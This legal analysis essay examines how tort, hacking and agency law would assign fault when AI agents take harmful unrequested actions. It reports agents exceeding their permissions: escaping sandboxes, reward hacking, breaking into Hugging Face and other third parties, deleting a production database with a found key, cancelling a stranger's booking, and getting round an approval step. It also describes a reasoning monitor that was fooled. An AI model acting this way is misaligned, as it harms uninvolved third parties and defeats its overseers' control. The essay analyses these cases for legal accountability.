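# Apportioning fault when an autonomous agent takes a harmful action nobody specified

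## The parties, the recorded incidents and the basic legal terms

An AI agent is a computer system, usually a large language model connected to other software, that plans and carries out a series of steps with real effects, such as changing files, sending messages or spending money. People give an agent a goal and leave the steps to it. Sometimes a step that no human asked for does harm. Courts then decide who bears the loss, mostly using rules that judges and legislatures developed for careless people, faulty goods and disobedient employees. In *They can book trips and manage work projects*, Simon Chesterman (2026) argues that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, and that the harder questions arise where delegation has become loss of control.

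### The storage example

Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its storage bill. While looking for savings, the agent finds a credential (a password or digital key) that nobody gave it, uses it, and deletes another company's data. That company loses $1,000,000.

Four parties are involved in this loss. The developer trained the underlying model. The deployer built the model into a product and gave it tools and permissions. The user set the agent its task. The third party is the company that lost its data. It had no contract with any of the other three, so it can neither sue under their terms of service nor be bound by them. Lawyers use "agent" for a person who acts on someone else's behalf. Here, "legal agent" means such a person, and "agent" alone means the AI system.

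The deletion is an unspecified action, meaning something the agent did that no human told it to do. Calling it unspecified does not settle whether someone should have expected it, which the parties will often dispute.

Suppose instead that the deleted data ran the alarms at a clinic, and a patient was injured when an alarm failed to sound. The agent's action is the same, but American courts compensate bodily injury much more readily than purely financial loss. A user who asked for a smaller storage bill would also have struggled to foresee harm to a patient.

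### Five kinds of unspecified action

"No human instructed it" covers very different events.

- A harmful means to an authorised goal. The storage example is of this kind. The user did want a lower bill, only not at another company's expense.
- A misreading of a vague instruction. Had the user written "get rid of anything we don't need", and had the agent counted the other company's files as unneeded, part of the trouble would lie in the wording.
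- A breach of an express instruction, such as "delete nothing without asking first".
- Pursuit of a goal nobody set. The agent might start collecting credentials for later use, which does nothing for the bill. Simon Willison (2026) recorded a possible real case in February, when an agent published a post attacking the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the plotting library matplotlib. Even there one could argue that the agent was still trying to get its code accepted, by ugly means.
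- An act that an outsider's input induces. A stranger plants a command in a document, and the agent comes across it in the course of its work and follows it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

The kind of incident matters to fault because it indicates who could have foreseen the harmful action and stopped it, such as a user who wrote a sloppy instruction or a developer whose model ignores clear ones.

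### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Most of the public record on the incidents of 2026 comes from companies that could become defendants, so their admissions deserve more weight than their reassurances.

The largest incident began during a test in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running several models through ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI was developer, deployer and user at once, because it had trained the models, given them their tools and set the task. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are sealed-off virtual computers, and meant them to have no internet access. But it let them fetch software packages from an internal service that had a limited connection to the outside. The agents exploited flaws in the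 service, used it as a message board to share findings, and got onto the internet. From 10 July they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and over the next few days they broke into its servers.

Hugging Face was the main victim. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, and compromised OpenAI's own research systems.

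OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. It also missed warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' traffic crashed the package service. The leaders who handled that outage did not know about the message board, and the tests resumed after their staff rebuilt the service. Emily Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds a detail that a claimant could use. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the intruder had touched its data. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that the intrusion had come from its own test. It has since conceded that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response.

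The break-in was mainly a harmful means to an authorised goal, but it also partly fits other categories. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck cheated by earning the score in a way the designers never intended, which developers call reward hacking. Within hours they had a way to produce the answers. They then attacked Hugging Face, largely because they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating and wanted to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents dropped their own tasks; one wrote in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary", which looks like pursuit of a goal nobody set. Another wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure and paused, but a fellow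 agent then posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. That is close to inducement by an outsider, except that the fellow agent was part of the same company's test. It is hard to judge whether any agent breached an express instruction because, as Forlini points out, OpenAI left the prompt out of its report.

During a training run that fed into the main model, OpenAI's process reinforced attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the tools. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the July incident. Although no one instructed the break-in, people chose the training process, and a court can examine that choice when considering the developer's fault.

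Published counts of the agents vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Hugging Face, the target of the attack, wrote of one "autonomous AI agent system". Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) gives tens of thousands for all the agents OpenAI ran on the test. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety organisation that investigated together with the evaluation group METR, so his figures are the closest to the evidence. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) instead puts "thousands" of agents on the board. That seems to be loose wording, since it cites the same 70,000 messages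 that the other accounts attribute to 1,200 agents. However, agents had used such boards since May, so a count over the whole period might well be higher. The number of agents has limited bearing on liability, because a single company ran them all.

The independent investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, which a negligence lawyer would want to examine. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to limit it to how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated.

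### Anthropic's four intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and later a fourth, from January 2026. It describes all four in an assessment published in September, after a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic commissioned the tests and an outside firm built them. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic naming the firm as Irregular. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a secret from a target machine. Each prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and unintentionally given it access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised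 real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner. The prompts also did not list the systems that were in bounds. As is normal for such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its products.

The victims were uninvolved third parties. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install their software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated third-party accounts before it stopped. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third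 parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The Opus 4.7 case is as clear an example of a misread instruction as any on record. In its reasoning, the model correctly identified the target as a real company, but it treated the company as part of the exercise anyway. When Anthropic re-ran parts of that episode with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 is more troubling. When Anthropic made it clearer in the transcript that the surroundings were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

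Anthropic calls all this behavior misaligned. Alignment means making a model pursue what its users and developer intend, within limits that protect others. The models kept to the exercise they had to solve but did not stay within those limits. Anthropic identifies two faults, biased reasoning (reading the evidence so as to justify carrying on) and recklessness (pressing on with a task even when that could cause harm). In law, however, recklessness is a person's state of mind, and that person would have to be someone at Anthropic or its partner.

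In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It withdrew that view in September but still believes they would not have happened in a properly isolated environment. These positions are compatible, and a claimant would rely on both. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned* quotes the company's admission that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense" where it needed several. Anthropic also checked whether its current safeguards would have caught the three incidents it studied closely. The hacking filters in one released product would have blocked all three. A newer monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed Mythos 5, because that reasoning insisted so persistently that the model's world was simulated that the monitor classified the model as harmless. A reasonable precaution therefore existed for these cases,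 although another that sounds just as reasonable would have failed. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

### A deleted database

In the laboratory cases, one or two companies fill every role except the victim's. More companies share the roles in the PocketOS deletion, which is the incident closest to the storage example. PocketOS is a small firm whose software helps car-rental businesses manage bookings, payments and vehicles. A coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. PocketOS was the user. Cursor, which makes the coding tool, was the deployer. Anthropic was the developer, since the tool was running Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, the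 cloud provider that stored the data, is a relevant fifth party.

PocketOS had given the agent a routine job in its staging environment, a practice copy of the system. The agent ran into a problem with a credential and then acted "entirely on its own initiative", according to the founder, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Markus Brinsa (2026) retells the event by asking who had handed out the authority. The agent found a digital key to the firm's Railway account in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. Nobody had given it the key for this job, but the agent could reach it. PocketOS had created the key to manage web domains, but it gave access to far more than that.

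In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the firm's founder, Jer Crane, criticised Cursor and the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that he emphasised the systems around them more. A single command could wipe the volume without confirmation. The backups were on the same volume and were deleted with it, and the most recent usable copy elsewhere was three months old. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explained that customers who delete a volume through the company's website have 48 hours to change their minds. The agent used the programming interface, where that delay did not apply.

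Car-rental firms lost access to their bookings, and TechRound reports that their staff could not match arriving customers to reservations. Those customers are the true third parties, since they had no contract with PocketOS, Cursor, Railway or Anthropic. Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The remaining harm was some days of disruption, which is much harder to value in money than a lost database.

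The press gave much attention to the agent's "written confession". Crane, whose post Cape Argus (2026) quotes, had asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the safety rules it had violated. The list is useful evidence that the agent had such rules, and therefore that it breached express instructions as well as using a harmful means. Anyone with the original instructions can check the list against them. But it is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a language model asked for an explanation will write a plausible one. Anthropic had the same problem with its own incidents, and conceded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

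### A gym waitlist

The Australian case is small and its evidence is shaky, but it shows a private individual as the user. Andrew Bird, from Melbourne, had a personal assistant running on OpenClaw, a program that connects an AI model to websites, calendars and payment services. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, Bird asked the agent to book his gym classes, and it got around the booking limits to reserve places months ahead. He then asked whether it could move him up a waitlist. The agent tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, and told Bird that he had gone from fourth to third. Bird asked it to undo the cancellation, but it could not.

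Bird had asked the agent what was possible, and it acted. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cybersecurity agency, issued a notice the day after the story broke. ASD (2026) treats the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. Bird had set the task and given the agent its access, and AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* lists him as the deployer. The booking software did not check whether the person cancelling a reservation was the person who held it. The stranger who lost a place in the queue could plausibly blame Bird, the maker of the booking software, the makers of OpenClaw or the developer of the model for a loss worth a few dollars.

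All of this comes from Bird's own account. He works for a company that sells AI products, which has made many readers suspicious. He has since deleted his blog post and declined an interview with the BBC. ASD relied on the ABC News report and did not claim to have investigated the incident. The case is better used as an illustration than as evidence of how often such incidents happen.

### What a victim has to prove

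A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order one party to compensate another. It is separate from crime. The victim brings the case, and the usual remedy is money. The central tort for accidents is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, and the claimant has to establish each of its elements:

- the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care;
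- the defendant breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable person or firm would have done;
- the breach in fact caused the harm, so that without it the harm would not have happened;
- the harm was of the kind that made the conduct risky in the first place, a limit that lawyers call proximate cause;
- the claimant suffered damage of a sort that the law compensates.

In the storage example, the third party would probably sue the deployer first. The third party would argue that a careful firm keeps an agent away from stray credentials, or at least makes it ask before it deletes anything. The deployer would reply that nobody could have expected an agent with a billing task to open other companies' accounts, though this was easier to argue before April 2026. If the third party wins against more than one defendant, the court also has to divide the damages under rules that vary by state.

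Strict liability removes the second element. The claimant still has to prove causation and harm, but the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply it to a short list of activities, such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. The choice between negligence and strict liability determines who pays for accidents that care cannot prevent. Suppose the deployer in the storage example contained, monitored and tested the agent as well as anyone in the industry could, and the agent got through anyway. The third party would bear the $1,000,000 loss under negligence, while the deployer would bear it under strict liability. Donald Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises this problem, arguing that negligence may not be an adequate framework if reasonable care in the use of agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. The strength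 of that argument depends on how many accidents reasonable care could not have prevented. The 2026 incidents are weak evidence for it, since in each of them somebody had left out a precaution that now looks ordinary.

### Products, legal agents and Restatements

Product liability law holds manufacturers and sellers liable for harm from defective products. Third parties can use it because victims can sue even if they bought nothing from the manufacturer or seller. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing error in one item, inadequate warnings from the seller, or its design. A design defect is a danger that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided or, in some states, one that consumers would not expect. When a court compares a design with a reasonable alternative, it comes close to judging the manufacturer's care, even though the whole field is often described as strict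 liability. The third party in the storage example would argue that a model that uses any credential it finds is badly designed, but would first have to persuade the court that the model, or the deployer's service, is a product.

Agency law governs cases where one person, the legal agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. It matters here because of vicarious liability, which makes one person liable for another's wrong on the basis of their relationship. For example, an employer is liable for the harm caused by a delivery driver's careless turn, even if the employer chose and trained the driver well.

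*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested at a Senate hearing about the Hugging Face break-in that people take the published accounts and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout. He said the result would read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession. The comparison is difficult to apply in law because an employee is a person, who can commit a wrong for which the employer then answers. Software is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort, so there may be no wrong for the company to answer for. There is no obvious human wrongdoer either, since Johnson notes that nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic directed or even suggested the hacks. According to Brinsa, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. That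 position rules out blaming the software but does not settle which of the humans and companies around it should pay.

Tort and agency law in the United States is mostly state law, so there are about fifty versions of it, and judges made most of it case by case. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes summaries of the common rules called Restatements, which are divided into numbered sections with comments and illustrations. A Restatement is not law. Courts can adopt, adapt or ignore its sections, though many adopt them. The Institute revises the Restatements in successive series, so a state whose courts follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts on defective products may reach a different result from one that follows the Third. England, Singapore and most of Canada inherited the same common-law tradition but have no equivalent of the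 Restatements, while the European Union has set its product liability rules through legislation. American legislatures can also override judge-made rules, and Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that members of Congress are already drafting bills in response to rogue agents.

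## Intent and carelessness as grounds of fault

A court has to find someone at fault before it can divide a loss among several parties. A defendant can be at fault for intending the wrong or for failing to take reasonable care. Intent seems promising in the storage example because hacking laws forbid using another company's credential to delete its data.

### Why hacking law needs a human who knew

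The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, allows both criminal charges and lawsuits by victims. One of its offences closely fits the storage example. The offence, as worded in the U.S. Code, covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and so causes damage and loss. Almost any computer connected to the internet is protected, and damage includes making data unavailable. The offender need not have intended the deletion, or even been careless about it. A victim whose losses reach $5,000 within a year may sue. The third party lost $1,000,000, so the only missing element is a person who intentionally accessed its account.

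Nobody in this case intended unauthorised access. The user wanted a smaller bill, and neither the deployer nor the developer knew that the third party's account was involved. The Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, its charging policy for the Act, tells prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. They can prove this with a technical barrier, a clear warning, or the defendant's own words and behaviour. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, but a private claimant must still satisfy the word "intentionally" in the statute.

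Evidence of this kind exists for the 2026 incidents, but it is in the agents' written reasoning. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. That sentence would be strong evidence for a conviction if a human intruder had written it, but coming from an agent it would not show a court what anyone at OpenAI knew. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not look to the Act, as it now stands, to deal with these hacks. An analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, says more generally that an agent's unpredictability arguably shields developers wherever the law requires knowing or wilful conduct.

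Singapore's courts have faced a simpler version of the problem. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes *Quoine v B2C2*, in which a glitch led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The losing side had to show that its counterparty knew of the mistake. The majority considered what the programmer knew when writing the program and upheld the trades. That works for a program that follows fixed rules, but the developer of a language model makes no comparable decision about any particular step, so the same inquiry would usually reveal no relevant knowledge.

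Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that companies can no longer say they did not know their agents would break into someone's systems. The first company could say so, but not those involved after a second, third and fourth incident. Companies do now know that their agents sometimes break in, but knowing of a risk falls short of intending an access. Tort law also treats a result as intended when a person is substantially certain it will follow, and a developer whose model runs millions of jobs may be practically certain that one of them will end in a break-in. But a carmaker is just as certain that its cars will kill people this year, and courts do not treat those deaths as intended. Kajunju's argument would be much stronger against a company that watched an intrusion happen and let it continue. It is also stronger in negligence, where it weakens the deployer's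 defence that nobody could have expected the break-in.

A claimant who cannot prove intent cannot rely on carelessness instead under the same Act. In the relevant offences, recklessness applies only to the damage that an intentional intruder causes, and the Act bars civil claims under it for negligent design of software. Unless Congress amends the Act, the third party has to turn to state tort law.

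### Judging the people behind the agent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that AI programs act on people's behalf and create risks for others but have no intentions. They say a court should therefore ask whether the people who designed, trained and used a program behaved reasonably.

Courts already have two ways to handle intent they cannot observe directly. They can presume it, as when they presume that people who injure others meant the consequences, or they can ignore it and measure conduct against an external standard, as in negligence. Ayres and Balkin propose using both for programs. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose for a human to be liable, the people behind a program would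 instead have to meet a standard of reasonableness.

They justify this by arguing that tests of actual intent exist mainly to protect human liberty. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The rule exists because people afraid of making an honest mistake would otherwise keep quiet about things worth saying. A program has no liberty to protect, and fear does not silence it. The companies that build programs may well hold back, but the law has long held manufacturers responsible for careless design regardless of what they intended.

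Under this approach, the third party in the storage example would no longer need to find a human who knew about the break-in, because carelessness by the deployer or the developer would be enough.

Ayres and Balkin add that people should not get a reduced duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. If the deployer had given the job to an employee who found the credential and deleted the data, the employee would have committed an intentional wrong, and the employer might have been vicariously liable however careful it was. If an agent does the same thing and the court asks only whether the deployer was reasonable, a careful deployer pays nothing, so using the agent has reduced the duty. Ayres and Balkin could reply that a court should ascribe intent to the program and hold the deployer responsible for an intentional wrong, and they do list strict liability among the possible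 standards. But then a careful deployer would pay damages that a reasonableness test would not require. Their worked examples, on defamation and copyright, both rely on reasonable design and do not resolve the conflict between that test and the rule against a reduced duty.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) dispute the premise that agents lack intentions. They argue that courts, which have never been able to look inside a mind, infer intent from conduct, such as whether someone who meets an obstacle changes approach or tries the same thing again. In one experiment, agents faced with deliberately introduced failures hardly ever repeated a failed command and mostly switched to another strategy. In another, which simulated 100 negotiations over a software licence, agents invented budget limits that their instructions had not mentioned. A court would infer purpose if a person did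 these things.

The experiments are modest evidence, because Anthropic's Claude Code built, ran and first evaluated them with little human steering, and because a system trained to finish tasks can be expected to look for another route. The two pairs also disagree less than their language suggests, since Gervais and Nay likewise want humans to answer for what agents do. In practice, they differ on how seriously a court would take the company's conduct. Gervais and Nay would treat a company as reckless, not merely negligent, if it deployed an agent in a high-risk setting knowing that the agent persistently works around obstacles. Recklessness can expose a defendant to punitive damages, which ordinary carelessness usually does not. For a victim who only wants the $1,000,000 back, reasonable care is still the easier ground, because a court can apply it without deciding anything about the software's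 intentions.

### The Hand formula

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from Learned Hand, a federal judge who set it out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A party owes a precaution when its cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

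We can apply the formula to the storage example with invented figures. If one storage job in 100,000 ends with the agent deleting another company's data, at a loss of $1,000,000, the expected loss is $10 a job. The user runs one such job, the deployer runs 10,000 a year, and the developer's model runs 5 million a year across many deployers' products.

| Party | Precaution | Cost | Expected loss prevented | Owed? |
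|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Software that blocks every deletion until the user confirms it; stops 90% of these accidents | $40,000 a year | $90,000 a year | Yes |
| Developer | Extra training against using credentials that nobody gave the agent; stops 20% | $3 million a year | $10 million a year | Yes |
| User | An hour spent clearing stray credentials out of its files; stops all of them | $60 | $10 | No |

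The deployer's $40,000 consists of $20,000 for building and maintaining the software and $20,000 of users' time, at two minutes a job and $60 an hour. Users' time is included because slowing a product down has a cost even if the deployer doesn't pay it. Whether a user owes the hour's work depends on how often it uses agents. A firm that runs 250 jobs a year would owe it, because the same hour would prevent $2,500 of expected loss.

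One party's duty also depends on what the others do. If every deployer installed the confirmation step, only a tenth of the accidents would remain. The developer's extra training would then cost $3 million and prevent $1 million of loss, so the developer would no longer have a duty to provide it. In litigation, each party therefore has a reason to argue that someone else's precaution was the sensible one. This defence is weak for a developer who knows that many deployers skip the confirmation step.

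*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that the formula is disputed, and predicts developers will argue that agents are so useful that even large risks are small by comparison. That argument misapplies the formula, which weighs the burden of one precaution against the harm it would prevent. The usefulness of agents therefore counts only to the extent that the precaution reduces it, and a precaution that takes two minutes of a user's time removes only a small part of it.

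### Evidence of what care required

Nobody knows the real probabilities, at least outside the companies, so a court would have to rely on other evidence of the standard.

Industry custom is the most familiar kind. Judges treat it as relevant but not decisive. The Supreme Court wrote in 1903 that "what ought to be done is fixed by a standard of reasonable prudence". Jurors may give custom more weight than that. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) describes an experiment in which a researcher, Jaeger, told participants either that 90% of people took a certain precaution or that only 10% did. Those who heard the higher figure judged failing to take the precaution about five points more negligent on a 21-point scale. This helps early defendants. While few deployers block unconfirmed deletions, a jury may hesitate to condemn one that does not, even if, by the arithmetic, it should have.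 Once most deployers block them, those that do not will find it harder to defend themselves.

Written standards can help or hurt a defendant. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that a future standard from NIST, the American standards agency, could help developers who followed it defend themselves, provided the accepted practice stands up to logical scrutiny. A company's own published safety framework can more easily be used against it. If the framework calls for testing that the company skipped, the claimant can show that the company itself thought the precaution worthwhile.

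Test results and earlier incidents show what a company knew, so a company that tests thoroughly creates evidence against itself. It still gains little by refusing to look for problems, because, as Gervais and Nay point out, criminal courts can treat deliberate avoidance of knowledge as knowledge, and stress-testing agents is feasible. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, in *Position*, suggest using published machine-learning research to identify the harms that developers should foresee and the steps they could reasonably take. A company would then find it harder to plead ignorance of a failure that other laboratories had already described.

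The victim has to find this evidence first. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI did not disclose either incident until outside researchers had uncovered it, and it probably had no legal duty to disclose them. The transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois require reports only of incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or that involve certain kinds of deception. The loss in the storage example is a thousandth of the financial threshold. A claimant might learn about similar accidents only after suing, when the court orders the defendant to hand over its records.

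Permissions and logs are easier to examine, since they show what the agent was able to do and what it did. *Acting with AI* (2026) bases a test, the Reasonable Agent Standard, on such features. Judges would consider whether the developer had built in checks on the agent's limits, points at which a human has to confirm an action, and logs detailed enough to show when the agent drifted from its task. They could do this without understanding how the model works. But a safeguard may be present and still fail. Participants in the IMDA discussions heard of an agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering's approval to release the fix. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval step. A court should therefore look at what the software prevented, and give little weight to an instruction the agent could ignore.

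Another approach judges an AI system by the harm it causes rather than by its safeguards. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all the humans and AI systems doing the same task. The court would not have to settle how the model works, but the result would depend heavily on how it defined the task. An agent might lose less data overall than human administrators do, yet be far more likely to delete a stranger's files. Whether it passed would depend on which of these the court measured. An agent that did better than average would also pass even if an easy precaution could have prevented the accident.

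An accident is sometimes enough evidence of fault on its own. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, points out in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without access to the underlying data. A driverless car often has one obvious company behind it, however. In the storage example, the break-in with a stranger's credential would similarly show that somebody had probably been careless, but it would leave open whether that was the developer, the deployer or the user.

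### When everyone was careful

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is concerned with cases in which the developer, deployer and user all took reasonable care, but the agent still did something that would be a crime if a human did it. "And yet no one could be liable under current law," he said in an interview that Stanciuc quotes. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three legal changes in response. The gap matters more because the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build.

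Software cannot commit a tort, so if a company was careful, there may be no wrong to hold it responsible for. The legal research institute LawAI discusses one solution: asking whether the agent's action would have broken the law if a human had taken it. A court could then identify a wrong, but it would still have to decide who is responsible for it.

The IMDA paper contains the most careful attempt to construct such a case. Between March and May 2026, more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community met to work through a hypothetical in which Alice uses a personal assistant agent made by Company Y. Every time she gives it a task, she tells it to ask before taking any high-impact action. One night she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent needs her details from a document held by a cloud provider, but the provider is down for maintenance, so the agent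 hacks its servers. This prolongs the outage and exposes the documents of other customers, some of whom become victims of identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent recognised that this was a high-impact action and that it would normally have consulted Alice, but noted that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

The group then listed what each party could reasonably have done:

- The developer could have trained the model to follow instructions, built in safeguards against illegal acts, and told its customers about any remaining weaknesses.
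- Company Y could have tested the agent for the same failings and given users a way to oversee it.
- Alice had already given the sensible instruction, and the group doubted that an ordinary user should have to watch an agent constantly.
- The supplier of the browser tool had provided something that worked as designed, though it might have blocked a website known to be harmful.

The group concluded that everyone might have taken reasonable care and the break-in could still have happened. This is possible, but the facts of the story do not establish it. They leave out what tests the developer and Company Y ran, and testing might well reveal that an agent ignores an instruction repeated with every task. But Alice's case is harder to prevent than the storage example. Software can easily recognise a deletion and hold it until someone confirms. An intrusion through a web browser may consist of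 clicks and typing that each look ordinary, so it is less clear what Company Y should have blocked.

Most of the group thought existing common law could deal with many cases. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) similarly argues that AI agents largely resemble traditional products, and that the problems they raise in proving causation resemble those in medical malpractice, where it may be uncertain whether treatment would have changed the outcome. He wants targeted refinements to tort law rather than an overhaul. The incidents of 2026 mostly support his view, since ordinary precautions were missing.

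A victim can also go uncompensated when somebody was careless. Several members of the Singapore group thought it might be practically impossible to find out what had gone wrong inside an agent or which company had caused it. Others replied that courts regularly deal with difficult evidence. The claim may also fail because the careless party owed the victim no duty. The Singapore group doubted that Company Y's relationship with strangers was close enough to create one, since a duty to them might amount to a duty to the whole world. In the United States, the Restatement (Third) of Torts states the ordinary duty of care for conduct that creates a risk of physical harm. The third party in the storage example would have to persuade a court that its lost data counts as physical harm or that some other duty applies. These obstacles would probably defeat more claims than Weil's pure case, at least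 for now.

The pure case may become more common if agents operate without any identifiable owner. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a Harvard team's scheme that classifies AI systems the way medieval English law classified animals. Most are like dogs, whose owners answer for them. The "wolves" are dangerous systems that nobody controls, and regulators might struggle to hold anyone accountable for them. The Hugging Face break-in, which Farrar offers as one version of this, is a poor fit because OpenAI owned and ran every agent involved.

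Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while the norms are still forming. But he thinks negligence liability can push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

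Under the invented figures, Calo and Weil can both be right. Without precautions, the developer's 5 million jobs cause 50 accidents a year. If the threat of negligence claims leads every deployer to install the confirmation step, it prevents 45 of them, which is the effect Calo has in mind. If each user runs only one job, no party owes any further precaution in the table, so the victims of the other five accidents bear $5 million in losses between them.

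Safer agents would not necessarily reduce the $5 million that victims bear. Suppose the accident rate fell to one job in a million. Without precautions, there would be five accidents a year. The confirmation step would save each deployer's potential victims only $9,000 a year, at a cost of $40,000. No deployer would be obliged to add the step, so victims would again bear $5 million.

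## Proximate cause when the agent chose the harmful step

A victim who proves that a company was careless still has to connect the carelessness to the loss. The carelessness must be a factual cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. It must also be a proximate cause, a requirement that excludes harms that came about by a fluke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the conventional view that only factual cause is about causation, and that proximate cause is a judgement about how far responsibility should reach.

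Both are harder to apply when the defendant's software chose the harmful step. Judges have said little about this because, according to Anat Lior in Drexel News Blog's *Q+A* (2025), most lawsuits over harm caused by AI settle before a ruling. The best guide is a line of older cases about trains, ships and paraffin lamps.

### Would the precaution have prevented the loss?

To prove factual cause in the storage example, the third party has to show that the missing precaution would probably have saved its data. Section 26 of the Restatement (Third), which Reynolds and Scales (2010) set out for defence lawyers in *New Duty and Causation Analysis*, requires the tortious part of the defendant's conduct to have made the difference. It is not enough that the data would still exist if the user had set no task or the developer had trained no model, because setting tasks and training models are not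 wrongs.

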